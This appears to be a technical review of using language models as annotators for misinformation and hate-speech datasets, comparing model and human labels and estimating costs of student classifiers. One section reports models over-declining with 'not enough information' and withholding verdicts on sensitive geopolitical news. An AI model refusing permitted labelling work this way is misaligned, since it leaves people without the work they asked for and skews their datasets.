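| Labeller | Accuracy | F1 | Average recall of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "misinformation" | 72.1% | 83.8% | 50% |
| Panel of 18 students | 70.1% | 81.0% | about 52% |
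| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.2% | 78.3% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.9% | 71.1% | 66% |

The last column averages the share of false posts and the share of accurate posts that each labeller recognised, so guessing gives 50%. This measure reverses the order of the labellers. GPT-3.5 recognised 12 of the 17 accurate posts, and GPT-4 Turbo recognised only 5. The students flagged about nine in ten of both the false and the accurate posts, even though the researchers had picked these 18 students from 25, partly for how well they matched the same labels.

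With 61 posts, each accuracy is also uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. According to the abstract, the 67.2% came from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, but the paper's comparison of prompts lists 72.1% for that method, the same score as giving every post the same label. The study therefore can't establish whether people or models are better at this task, but it suggests that neither can tell much from the text of a post alone.

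Some higher figures from the same period have a different problem, because the models helped produce the labels they were tested against. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Chatrath, Lotif and Raza (2024) had five small open-weight models label summaries of North American political news as factually correct or incorrect. The best, Llama 3 8B with five examples in its prompt, matched the reference labels on 89.3% of items. Those reference labels began as the models' majority vote, which human reviewers then corrected. Reviewers tend to leave plausible labels unchanged, so the models were partly compared with their own answers. On a sample of 500, the reference labels agreed with Llama 3 8B on 87.2% of items, but two judge models from outside the group agreed with it on only 76.4% and 79.6%.

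DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked, using the site's six-point scale. Standard models without evidence had a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3. The scoring is harsh, because answering "mostly false" when PolitiFact chose "false" counts as completely wrong. Models that reason before answering scored 0.06 higher on average.

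Scores rose to as much as 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the search system put the right article among the first six in 98% of cases, so the models mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its rating. As with VeriTaS, this is good evidence only that models can copy a journalist's verdict. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but here too the model often found PolitiFact's published verdict, as 46% of its replies linked to the exact article.

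### What newer models have changed

Tests take months to run and publish, so most results in late 2026 cover models one generation older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These results are better treated as a minimum for what current models can do.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, tested GPT-5.4 on six collections of claims, with and without OpenAI's own web search. The figures are accuracies:

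| Collection | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (political and general claims) | 53.4% | 77.0% |
| QuanTemp++ (claims about numbers and dates) | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| ClaimPlus (recent claims) | 51.3% | 66.9% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Climate-FEVER (climate claims) | 48.6% | 45.6% |

Search helped most with claims about a particular event or figure. Always answering "refuted" would score about 60% on AVeriTeC. Without search, GPT-5.4 scored lower than that, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 61.4%, which is no real improvement. Even with search, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 was only 48.5%, because it did badly on the rarer verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".

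Some of GPT-5.4's 77.0% may also come from copying the journalists' answers. Wang, Qiu and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites and pages newer than the claim for agents that used their shared search tools, but GPT-5.4 used its provider's search. Their own model, which has only 8 billion parameters and was trained specifically to search and check claims, scored 75.4% on AVeriTeC under those restrictions. This suggests a model can get a similar score without the journalists' answers.

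A model can judge claims less accurately with poor evidence than with none. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions. It was right on 51 from the claim alone, on 55 with evidence collected by human annotators, and on only 24 with passages found by a simple word-matching search. When the model could ask for a second search, it got 30 right. Its instructions were to judge the relationship between the claim and the evidence, so irrelevant passages probably led it to discard what it already knew.

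The model gave 51 correct answers from memory, or 81% of the sample. This is far above GPT-5.4's 53.4%, but the samples and prompts differ. Some of the model's answers may come from fact-checks in its training data, which would not help with a new claim. On 55 climate posts from social media, the same model scored 69.1% from memory and 70.9% with the annotators' evidence. That evidence added only one correct answer, so better searching can't help much on these posts.

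The newest models do very well when the evidence is complete and the question is narrow. In *SciTrue* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked scientific claims against the tables and figures they came from and reached an F1 of 84.5 out of 100. When choosing between two alternatives, it reached 97.4, compared with 92.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. Older and smaller models did much worse on figures than on tables, but the gap was under three points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

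Access to recent information has also improved. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on daily news questions for 14 days. The best ones answered about 95% correctly, while the best systems on a similar test in 2022 managed roughly 60%. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in 7. Answering a question about a reported event is easier than judging a misleading claim, because an article usually contains the answer. But a labeller with search no longer has to fail on a story just because it is new.

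### Models that decline to answer

Many of the remaining errors occur when a model answers "not enough information" instead of giving a verdict. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-weight models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with the annotators' evidence mixed with passages about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model labelled 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family labelled only 156 correctly. The larger model answered "not enough information" far more often and was no more accurate on the claims it decided. Running the smaller model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and taking the majority label raised its total correct to 196.

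The researchers also removed the relevant evidence, leaving only unrelated passages, so that declining was the right response. The models still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims, perhaps relying on memory for some of them. *LiveFact* (2026) found the same caution in GPT-5.2, a larger commercial model. When the supplied evidence explicitly contradicted a recent news claim, the model's main error was declining to call the claim fake.

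When a model labels training data, an unnecessary refusal does less harm than a wrong verdict, because a person can label the item instead. Refusals do more harm if they are concentrated on one kind of claim. *LiveFact* identifies sensitive geopolitical news as a subject on which models withhold verdicts, and a training set made up only of the items they labelled would contain few examples of it.

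A model's error rate can also differ between true and false claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to score how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, then split the scores into two classes. The model correctly classified 90.8% of the false or mostly false claims, but only 65.7% of the true or mostly true ones. Since only 201 claims were true or mostly true, its overall accuracy works out at about 88%, slightly below the 91% that would result from labelling every claim false.

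The model's macro-F1 of 0.725 is much better than the 0.48 it would get by giving every claim the same label, so it learned something from the claims. But of the roughly 310 claims it placed in the true group, PolitiFact had rated fewer than half true or mostly true. A team that wants examples of accurate statements from such a source should have people check them.

The wording of the instructions still affects how well strong models agree with human labels. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) covers a related task, finding made-up content in chatbots' answers. GPT-5.4's kappa with a human annotator was 0.30 under one prompt and 0.79 under another, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.80 with the prompt that gave GPT-5.4 its 0.30. A second person reached 0.83 on a subset of the answers. When the answers were cut off partway, the second person's kappa fell to 0.75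 and GPT-5.4's best to 0.60. Many social media posts are fragments of a longer exchange, so agreement on them may also be lower.

### Credibility

A page's credibility is separate from the truth of any particular claim in it. Landrove and colleagues' assessors graded the credibility of health pages as low, good or excellent, considering each page's purpose, correctness, expertise and trustworthiness. GPT-4o mini's agreement with them never exceeded a kappa of 0.04, which is chance level. Earlier work on credibility judgements found a median kappa of 0.44 between people, which is only moderate agreement. That work used different assessors and pages, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain.

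The model's grades differed from the human grades by about 0.35 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. If most pages have the same grade, this difference is not evidence of skill, because a labeller who always chose that grade would come about as close.

One page in the collection answered a search about whether an ankle brace can help heal Achilles tendinitis. It was a shop's sales page praising a particular brace's quality and its benefits for recovery. The assessors gave it a low credibility grade and the model gave it a high one. The text is fluent and on topic, so a model that relies only on the text has little basis for a low grade. The assessors noticed that the writer wanted to sell something. This weakness matters more for disinformation sites than for shops, because disinformation sites often imitate the look and tone of professional sources.

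The researchers also combined the model's grades for usefulness, stance and credibility to rank the search engines in three yearly competitions. They compared these rankings with the official ones on a scale where 1 means identical, and got 0.72 for 2019, 0.15 for 2021 and 0.86 for 2022. Errors on single pages can average out when comparing search engines, but the 2021 result shows that they don't always.

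GPT-4o mini was a small, cheap model in 2024, and a trial with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results. A current model that can look up the publisher may do much better, since judging credibility depends largely on information that isn't on the page. The finding is still a good reason to run a small test before using any model to label credibility, particularly as the same model and prompts did reasonably well on usefulness.

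### Intent

In Wojtczak and colleagues' study, people and models differed most on questions about the purpose of a post and how readers would take it. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer as the student panel on only 23.8% of these questions, compared with about 60% for individual students. It agreed with the panel more often, 63.4% of the time, on questions about how users would engage with a post, which also involve other people.

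Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they had meant. The model's 23.8% and the students' 60% therefore measure how often each agreed with the panel's guess. One post recommended raw vegetable juice as a cure for serious illness. The model treated it as a personal story, while the students worried that people might give up medical care. Their concern is reasonable, but it is about the post's likely effect and doesn't show whether the writer believed the juice worked.

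The model's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.72 with correctness for questions about a post's content, but only 0.33 for questions about intent, which was too weak to distinguish from chance in this sample. A team could not have used the model's stated confidence to separate correct answers about intent from incorrect ones.

Newer models might close much of this gap, given how well they matched the doctoral students on political texts, but they would still be reproducing a human guess. For a project that needs evidence of deliberate deception, the accounts behind the posts and how they coordinate are more informative than a better reading of a single text.

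### When the human label is wrong

All of these scores are calculated as if the human label were correct, which it often isn't. Landrove and colleagues describe a page about the question "Can cancer be inherited?" that lists cancer among inherited diseases with several causes. The human assessor marked the page as not supporting the idea that cancer can be inherited, but the model marked it as supporting that idea. The model was plainly right, but the study counts its label as a mistake.

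Usmanova and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently review 40 supposed errors by fact-checking systems. Both models attributed 38% of the cases to a wrong or debatable reference label. One was a sarcastic post saying that scientists had proved global warming to be "fake news", which the dataset labels by its literal meaning. The two models agreed on only 72% of cases (a kappa of 0.55), and they may be biased towards other models' answers. But the human experts in Thibault and colleagues' audit had also found many of a model's supposed errors defensible.

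Wrong reference labels can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose the human labels on a yes/no question are right 90% of the time. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators'. It matches the human label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

Model B is right only 92% of the time, but it repeats half of the annotators' mistakes. The model and the annotators are both right on 87% of items and both wrong on 5%, so their labels match 92% of the time. The worse model therefore scores six points higher than the better one on this test. A model that has learned from data with the same faults as the test set has the same advantage.

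Agreement also depends on how strictly each annotator applies the rules. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. It agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The annotators labelled different samples, which may explain part of the gap. But the model also marked down 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. If the rule was meant to be applied that strictly, the model may have labelled those claims more accurately than the annotator did.

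In the 14 political science projects, the models disagreed among themselves about the texts that the students disagreed about, and clearer rules raised agreement both among people and between people and models. The researchers argue from this that a human label should not automatically win when it differs from a model's. Their argument is sound for labels that depend on how someone reads a text, but weaker for labels of truth, where the evidence can settle the matter and people and models may share the same false belief. The findings also don't establish that a model can replace the annotators on a given project, which statisticians have developed formal tests to assess.

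The natural remedy is for an expert to recheck the items on which the model and human labels differ. This corrects human mistakes on those items, but it always biases the score in the model's favour, because the expert never sees the items that both got wrong. In the example with model B, those make up 5% of the data. Finding them requires rechecking some of the items on which the two labels agree.

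## Training a classifier on model labels

A team can use a language model's labels as its final answers, or it can train a smaller classifier on them. Researchers call the large model the teacher and the smaller classifier the student. The teacher labels a few thousand posts, the student trains on those labels just as it would on human ones, and the team tests the student on a gold set. After that, only the student classifies new posts.

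Pangakis and Wolken trained classifiers on 1,000 GPT-4 labels for each of their 14 social science tasks. The median F1 of the BERT classifiers was only 0.006 below that of GPT-4's own labels. However, they warn that training a classifier this way does not remove the labelling model's biases.

### When a student pays for itself

The usual reason for training a student is price. Suppose a team has N posts to classify and the teacher labels n of them for training. The two routes cost

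teacher on everything = N × teacher price

teacher and student = n × teacher price + set-up + (N − n) × student price

and they cost the same when

N = n + set-up ÷ (teacher price − student price)

The computing is cheap. Hakimi and colleagues trained a classifier on 24,774 comments in about half an hour on a graphics chip, which cost $1.45 at their quoted rental price of $2.79 an hour. Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding (2024), in *Fake News Detection*, measured a speed of 200 news articles a second for BERT. At that speed and the same rental price, classifying 1,000 posts costs 0.4 cents. The main set-up cost is the labour of training and testing the classifier, for which one day at $30 an hour is a reasonable guess. The gold set costs the same on both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

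With 25,000 posts for training, the break-even points are:

| Teacher, labelling from the text alone | Price per 1,000 posts | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $6.00 | 65,000 posts |
| GPT-5.2, at the bulk price Hakimi and colleagues paid | $1.08 | 250,000 posts |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.075 | 3.4 million posts |

If the set-up takes a week instead of a day, the last figure rises to about 17 million. Cheap models have considerably weakened the case for training a student classifier. At the token counts assumed here, GPT-6 Luna would label the 6.2 million tweets in Pangakis and Wolken's estimate for about $465, compared with the $8,990 they calculated for GPT-4. A team with a hundred thousand posts should usually label them all with a cheap model, if the model labels well enough.

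Price affects which model people choose to label training data. *Beyond Binary Detection* set out to classify about 134,000 Reddit posts on cancer. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher F1 than the other models, but the paper chose another, partly because GPT-5.5 cost more and partly because it generally missed more misinformation.

A teacher that searches the web costs far more, $196 per 1,000 posts in the earlier calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a student would probably pay for itself almost at once. However, the student receives only the text and can't look anything up, so it would learn which topics and phrases tend to go with "refuted" verdicts, much as detectors trained on ISOT learned publishers' habits. Students are better suited to labels that a reader can give from the post itself.

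### Speed, privacy and model versions

Speed matters as much as price on a busy platform, where ten million posts a day means 116 a second. The open-weight model Qwen3.5 took 26 chip-hours to label Hakimi and colleagues' 25,974 comments when it reasoned before answering, and 2.5 chip-hours when it didn't. At those rates, labelling ten million posts a day would occupy about 420 chips with reasoning and 40 without. One chip running BERT at the speed Raza and colleagues measured could label 17 million posts a day. Reasoning also helped little in this case, since classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels had almost the same scores whether or not it had reasoned.

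If a team runs the student classifier on its own machines, the teacher model's provider receives only the training sample, and the team can choose public posts for that. This privacy matters for fact-checkers' tiplines, where people forward messages from private chats. Running an open-weight teacher locally offers the same protection but needs more computing power.

A student also stays the same until its owner retrains it, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model, as Google did during Wang and colleagues' election study. Pangakis and Wolken repeated their GPT-4 labelling after six months and found small improvements of 0.007 in accuracy and 0.022 in F1. This is reassuring, but the comparison covers only one model and one six-month period.

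The team will eventually have to retrain the classifier to handle new stories, and by then the original teacher model may no longer be available. Its replacement may separate the categories slightly differently. Relabelling the whole training set with the new teacher is safer than mixing two teachers' labels, and affordable at these prices.

The team first has to check that it may train on the teacher's output. Companies that sell access to language models have commonly barred customers from using the output to develop competing models. A classifier that sorts posts into two categories hardly competes with a chatbot, but the terms differ between companies and change over time, so the team should read the current version and keep a dated copy. Using an open-weight model can avoid this restriction. Qwen3.5, for example, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict the use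 of the model's output.

### How much random errors cost

Teachers make mistakes, and a simple rule gives the cost of random ones. Write a post in the category as +1 and any other post as −1. If the teacher flips a fraction e of the labels at random, the average label on posts that are truly +1 is (1 − e) − e, or 1 − 2e. The signal shrinks by that factor, while the random scatter around it stays about the same size. Averaging over n labels reduces the scatter in proportion to √n, so the ratio of signal to scatter is proportional to (1 − 2e)√n. Clean labels would give the same ratio if there were

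n × (1 − 2e)²

of them. At an error rate of 20%, 24,774 labels are worth 24,774 × 0.36, or about 8,900 clean ones. At 50% the labels are coin tosses and are worth nothing. The rule comes from simple averaging, so for a neural network it is only a rough guide.

An experiment by Pangakis and Wolken fits the idea that students tolerate scattered errors. They had GPT-4 label each item three times at a temperature that allowed some randomness. Labels were clearly more accurate for the roughly 85% of items that got the same label every time. Even so, dropping the other items from the training data left the students' F1 almost unchanged, at 0.004 lower on average.

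The rule fails when errors depend on what the post is about. Suppose a teacher marks every post about vaccine side effects as misinformation, that 5% of posts are on this subject, and that four in five of them are accurate. The teacher's overall error rate is then 4%, and by the rule 25,000 of its labels would be as useful as about 21,000 clean ones. But because the teacher gives all these posts the same label, the student will learn to flag the subject and will be wrong about four in five posts on it. More labels would only make it more confident. The 3.2 million accusation-based labels that Maarouf and colleagues tried failed in the same way.

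The rule also assumes that errors are equally common in both categories and that neither category is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are false, a random error rate of 2% labels 1,980 accurate posts as false, along with 980 posts that are false. Two thirds of the posts labelled false in the student's training data are then accurate.

*Beyond Binary Detection* gives a real example of this. In a human-labelled test, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash each found 98% of the misinformation and had an F1 of about 0.89, which implies that about 82% of their flags were correct. On the whole corpus, they flagged 2,933 and 3,680 posts, but both flagged only 1,730 of the same posts. If each model also found 98% of the misinformation in the corpus, both found at least 96% of it, so the corpus held at most about 1,800 such posts. In that case, at most 60% of GPT-4o's flags and 48% of Gemini's were correct. The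 researchers kept only the 1,730 posts that both models flagged, a sensible step to consider for anyone training a student model on a rare category.

### The best matched comparison

Hakimi and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of human and model labels as training data. Their task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, not disinformation. A reader can mostly judge hostility from the text, so the results apply better to identifying propaganda or narratives than to judging whether claims are true.

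They collected comments from the accounts of six German political parties between January 2024 and September 2025. After cleaning, 277,902 remained, and the open-weight model Llama 3.3 selected 25,974 that discussed immigration. To check this filter, they had GPT-5.2 reread 500 rejected comments, and it found none about immigration. The researchers acknowledge that a human check would have been more convincing.

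People and models then answered the same two questions about each comment:

1. Does it refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems?

A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Splitting the question improved agreement for both the human annotators and GPT-5.2. In a trial with a single question, ten people had a kappa of 0.175, while annotators in the main study, which used two questions, had an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49. GPT-5.2's agreement with the gold set rose from 77.3% with one question to 84.4% with two. With one question, it tended to flag any comment that combined words about immigration with a negative tone, including complaints about welfare policy.

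The researchers trained four classifiers, each starting from a different pretrained language model. They trained each one ten times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. The table shows macro-F1 on 1,020 gold comments.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | Same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2 labels | Full pool, 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | Full pool, Qwen3.5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.739 |
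| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.724 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.730 |
| Average | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.750 | 0.735 |

With the same training comments, GPT-5.2's labels worked as well as human labels for three classifiers and better for ModernGBERT. With the full pool, GPT-5.2's labels gave better results than human labels for three classifiers and worse results for german-bert. The largest gain was 0.045, for ModernGBERT, which the researchers use for their main figures. The average gain across all four classifiers was 0.019, which is small for a test with 221 hostile comments, although testing every classifier on the same comments makes the comparison steadier. Qwen3.5's labels gave about the same results as the human ones.

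The noise rule suggests that the gain should have been larger. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80% of the gold comments. If they err independently, each has an error rate of about 11%, and the 3,800 human labels are equivalent to about 2,300 clean ones. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the gold set on 15.6% of comments, so its 24,774 labels should be equivalent to about 11,700 clean ones, five times as many. Yet the average gain was 0.019, and german-bert did worse with the full pool than with 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels. Some of this is the usual diminishing returns as training sets grow, but consistent errors in GPT-5.2's labels would also produce this pattern.

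### The price and speed of the human labels

The paper puts the cost at $316 for the 3,800 human labels and about $28 for GPT-5.2 to label the full pool, a ratio of about eleven to one. The $316 is based on the average human labelling cost per comment, but the gold comments took three to six judgements each and the training comments took only one. The main round of 6,650 judgements cost about $288 with platform fees, so at the same price per judgement the 3,800 training labels cost about $165. GPT-5.2 therefore cost about a sixth as much, and it labelled more than six times as many comments.

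The six annotators were each paid for 20 minutes of testing, an hour of trial annotation and three hours of main annotation, or 26 hours between them. They made 8,150 judgements, an average of 11.5 seconds of paid time per judgement. In the main round, which supplied the training labels, the average was 9.7 seconds. The median comment in the pool has 13 words, so reading it takes perhaps four seconds, which leaves about six to answer two questions. The annotators may have worked faster or slower than the paid times suggest.

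The study's human labels are a fair sample of inexpensive crowd work. All six annotators passed every attention check in the main round, and their majority labels on the gold comments mostly matched an expert's. But only one annotator labelled each training comment, and the annotators' standards varied. In the main round, one called 37% of comments hostile and another called 16% hostile. Three votes per comment, longer training or discussion of hard cases would have produced better human labels at a higher price. The study therefore supports replacing quick crowd labels with model labels on this kind of task, but it is much weaker evidence for replacing trained annotators.

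Two other design choices could bias the result, in opposite directions. The same six people made the training labels and the gold labels, so the test may favour classifiers that share their labelling habits. An earlier set of GPT-5.2 labels guided the selection of the 5,000 comments that people annotated. Qwen3.5 had no part in that selection, and classifiers trained on its labels only equalled the human-trained ones, so the selection could partly explain the advantage of classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels.

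### Errors that the average score hides

Hakimi and colleagues used a program to sort the comments into 22 topics. On border control, both teacher models flagged far more comments than people did. In a sample of 51, GPT-5.2 flagged about 82% and people flagged about 33%. No version of the prompt or model closed the gap. Many of the comments attacked politicians or policy instead of immigrants. One asked who had caused the situation in 2015, when Germany let in large numbers of refugees.

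Classifiers trained on model labels inherited this tendency. They made four to five times as many false alarms on border control as its share of the test set would predict, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. But only about 11 test comments concerned border control, so leaving them out changes macro-F1 by at most 0.004. A team that looked only at the overall score would miss the problem, though a party or campaign group whose supporters mostly discuss borders would certainly notice it. The human figure for this topic is also uncertain, since annotators agreed on only 61% of their paired judgements about it.

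Over-flagging was not limited to one topic. In the paper, GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the full pool as hostile, close to the 21.7% in the gold set, but the match is partly a coincidence because the researchers had deliberately enriched the sample they gave to people. On the same 5,000 comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 28.1% and people flagged 22.8%. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels made just over two false alarms for every miss, about the same as classifiers trained on human labels. Those trained on Qwen3.5's labels made over three.

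The students were also more confident in their errors than classifiers trained on human labels. Those classifiers made between 2% and 14% of their errors with a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for students of GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% for students of Qwen3.5. Many moderation systems send only low-confidence cases to a person, so they would catch fewer of the students' errors. The study can't establish that model labels are the cause, because the students also trained on 6.5 times as many examples. Either way, a team that switches to a student should also have people review a few of its high-confidence posts.

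### Careful human labels against many model labels

An experiment in another field has the stronger human baseline. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise tweets containing concrete information about a cyber threat. Two experts labelled 2,000 tweets and agreed with a kappa of 0.89. The researchers dropped the 103 tweets on which the experts differed, kept 400 for testing and trained on the other 1,497. Llama 3.3 labelled another 11,451 tweets.

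Each of four classifiers, run with five seeds, had a higher average F1 when trained on the 1,497 expert labels than on the 11,451 model labels, by 0.011 to 0.023. With equal numbers of expert and model labels, the gap grew to about 0.03. Llama 3.3 had matched the experts on about 90% of a sample, so by the noise rule its 11,451 labels should have been as useful as about 7,400 clean ones, five times the experts' total. Its errors must have been largely consistent rather than random. Adding the model labels to the expert labels also lowered the score of three of the four classifiers, which random errors would be unlikely to do.

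The whole job cost less than 70 cents in model fees, and the student models had F1 scores above 0.92, which would be good value for many purposes. The labels came from a 2024 model given no examples, and a current teacher model might close the gap. The test slightly favours the experts because it contains only tweets on which the same two people agreed.

The 14 tasks of Pangakis and Wolken gave a similar picture with 1,000 labels on each side. The figures are medians over the tasks:

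| Classifier and training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 human labels | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

A team that could afford only 250 human labels would have done much better with 1,000 from GPT-4. The classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels found more of the relevant texts but also wrongly flagged many more. The worst case was a task on references to political groups, where BERT had a precision of 0.71 with human labels and 0.21 with GPT-4's. GPT-4 itself had a precision of only 0.30 there, so BERT learned a definition that was too broad. The researchers had already adjusted GPT-4's prompts to fix errors of this kind before it labelled the training data.

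Higher recall can be useful if people check every flag. It is a problem for rare categories, where false alarms already outnumber correct flags.

### Claim matching with SynDy

Studies closer to disinformation are fewer and less well controlled. The best controlled is on claim matching, or finding an existing fact-check for a new post. Shliselberg, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SYNDY*, built a system for small organisations that answer questions from immigrant communities, whose rumours mainstream fact-checkers often miss. Given a topic, the system uses a GPT model to suggest search words and collects posts from Reddit. The model then extracts the claim and topic from each post. The system also records pairs of claims that support or undermine each other. A second program merges differently worded labels with the same meaning. Smaller models then train on the result.

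To test the labels, the researchers ran four tests on three existing datasets. In each test they trained the same small model on human labels and on SynDy's labels, and scored both versions against human labels:

| Task and dataset | No task training | Human labels | SynDy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim matching, CheckThat! 2022 | 0.824 | 0.927 | 0.927 |
| Sorting posts by topic, Cardiff NLP | 0.660 | 0.753 | 0.702 |
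| Sorting posts by topic, Perspectrum | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Relation between claims, Perspectrum | n/a | 0.907 | 0.863 |

The first three rows give mean average precision. If each post has one correct match, a post scores 1 when that match is first in the system's list, one half when it is second, one third when it is third, and so on. The last row gives macro-F1. Systems trained on SynDy's labels scored the same as those trained on human labels for claim matching, higher on one of the other tests and lower on two. The researchers suggest that the higher score may come from having more labels.

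Claim matching suits a language model because the model only has to judge whether two texts make the same claim. A journalist has already decided whether the claim is true. A tipline built this way can answer a forwarded message with a published fact-check, but it can't help with a rumour that nobody has checked. The paper describes the model's labels as much cheaper than human ones but gives no cost figures.

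### Fake news and media bias

To test labels for fake news, Raza and colleagues collected about 30,000 political news articles published between May and October 2023 and had GPT-4 Turbo label 10,000 of them as real or fake, with two examples in the prompt. Four experts and four students then reviewed every label over four weeks and settled disagreements in meetings. Agreement among the reviewers was about 72%. For comparison, the researchers took 10,000 articles from NELA-GT-2022, whose weak labels come from ratings of the publisher.

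They trained the same models on each collection. RoBERTa had an F1 of 89.7 out of 100 with the reviewed GPT-4 labels and 83.6 with the publisher labels, and BERT had 85.2 and 78.8. The paper concludes that the GPT-4 labels are more accurate, but the experiment can't show this because each classifier was tested on articles from its own collection, labelled the same way as its training articles. A higher score means only that the labels are easier to predict from the text. Labels can be very easy to predict and still be a poor guide to truth, as ISOT's were. A fair comparison would test both classifiers on the same articles with independent human labels.

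The human review was also less thorough than it sounds. If each of the eight people reviewed 10,000 articles in 20 eight-hour days, they handled 500 a day, or about one a minute. Each article had more than 150 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. That leaves too little time to check the facts of a news story, so the reviewers probably judged whether GPT-4's label looked plausible. At that rate the review took about 1,300 hours, more than one careful annotator would need to label all 10,000 articles from scratch at five minutes each, so the study provides no evidence that AI labels save labour.

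The student model does not have to be large. The researchers also trained two models of 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, which did worse than the small ones, with F1 scores of 77.4 and 80.2 on the GPT-4 labels.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) built Annolexical, a dataset of over 48,000 examples that several language models labelled for media bias, a neighbouring task that concerns slanted wording. They tested a classifier trained on it on two datasets with human labels, BABE and BASIL. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) reports that BABE's annotators had at least six months of experience with media bias and discussed their annotations weekly at first, which makes their labels a better standard than a quick crowd vote.

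The student scored 5% to 9% higher than every one of its teachers on the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. Depending on the dataset, it came close to a classifier trained on human labels or beat it. A student can outdo its teachers when their mistakes are scattered, because it learns the pattern that most of the labels share, but it can't learn to correct mistakes the teachers have in common. Horych and colleagues also stress-tested the student's behaviour and found limitations that the benchmark scores had not shown.

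### Giving unreliable annotators less weight

A team can give labels from less reliable annotators less weight in training. Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues tried this in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (2024), using a dataset on the war between Russia and Ukraine. They took 350 false claims from EUvsDisinfo, a collection of debunked claims, and used a search engine to pair each with ten posts from X. Six computer science students labelled 2,096 of the pairs according to whether the post repeated the claim, debunked it or did neither. Their average agreement (alpha) was 0.58.

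The method needs some repeated labels to measure reliability, so the team planned for pairs of students to label a third of the items twice between them. After a two-week break, the students also relabelled half of the items that only they had seen. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Measure each student's agreement with the others on shared items.
2. Measure each student's agreement with their own earlier answers.
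3. Average the two figures and divide by the group's mean, so that a typical student has a weight w of 1.
4. Multiply the penalty for each training item by the weight of whoever labelled it.

The loss for a post with label y and score p becomes

w × [−y ln(p) − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The students also rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned these ratings into soft labels. With two categories, a confidence of 5 gives a probability of 1 for the chosen category and a confidence of 3 gives 0.75.

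Macro-F1 rose from 0.699 to 0.740 for one classifier and from 0.738 to 0.756 for another when the researchers used both weights and soft labels. These gains are smaller than the standard deviation between test runs, which reached 0.06 and 0.07. Each run had only about 16 posts that repeated a false claim, so one or two posts could move the score noticeably. With ordinary labels, the same weights lowered both scores.

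The weights ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04. A post labelled 1 with a score of 0.2 has a penalty of 1.61, which these weights change to between 1.54 and 1.67. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to have produced a gain of 0.04. Six students on the same course may be too alike for weighting to matter.

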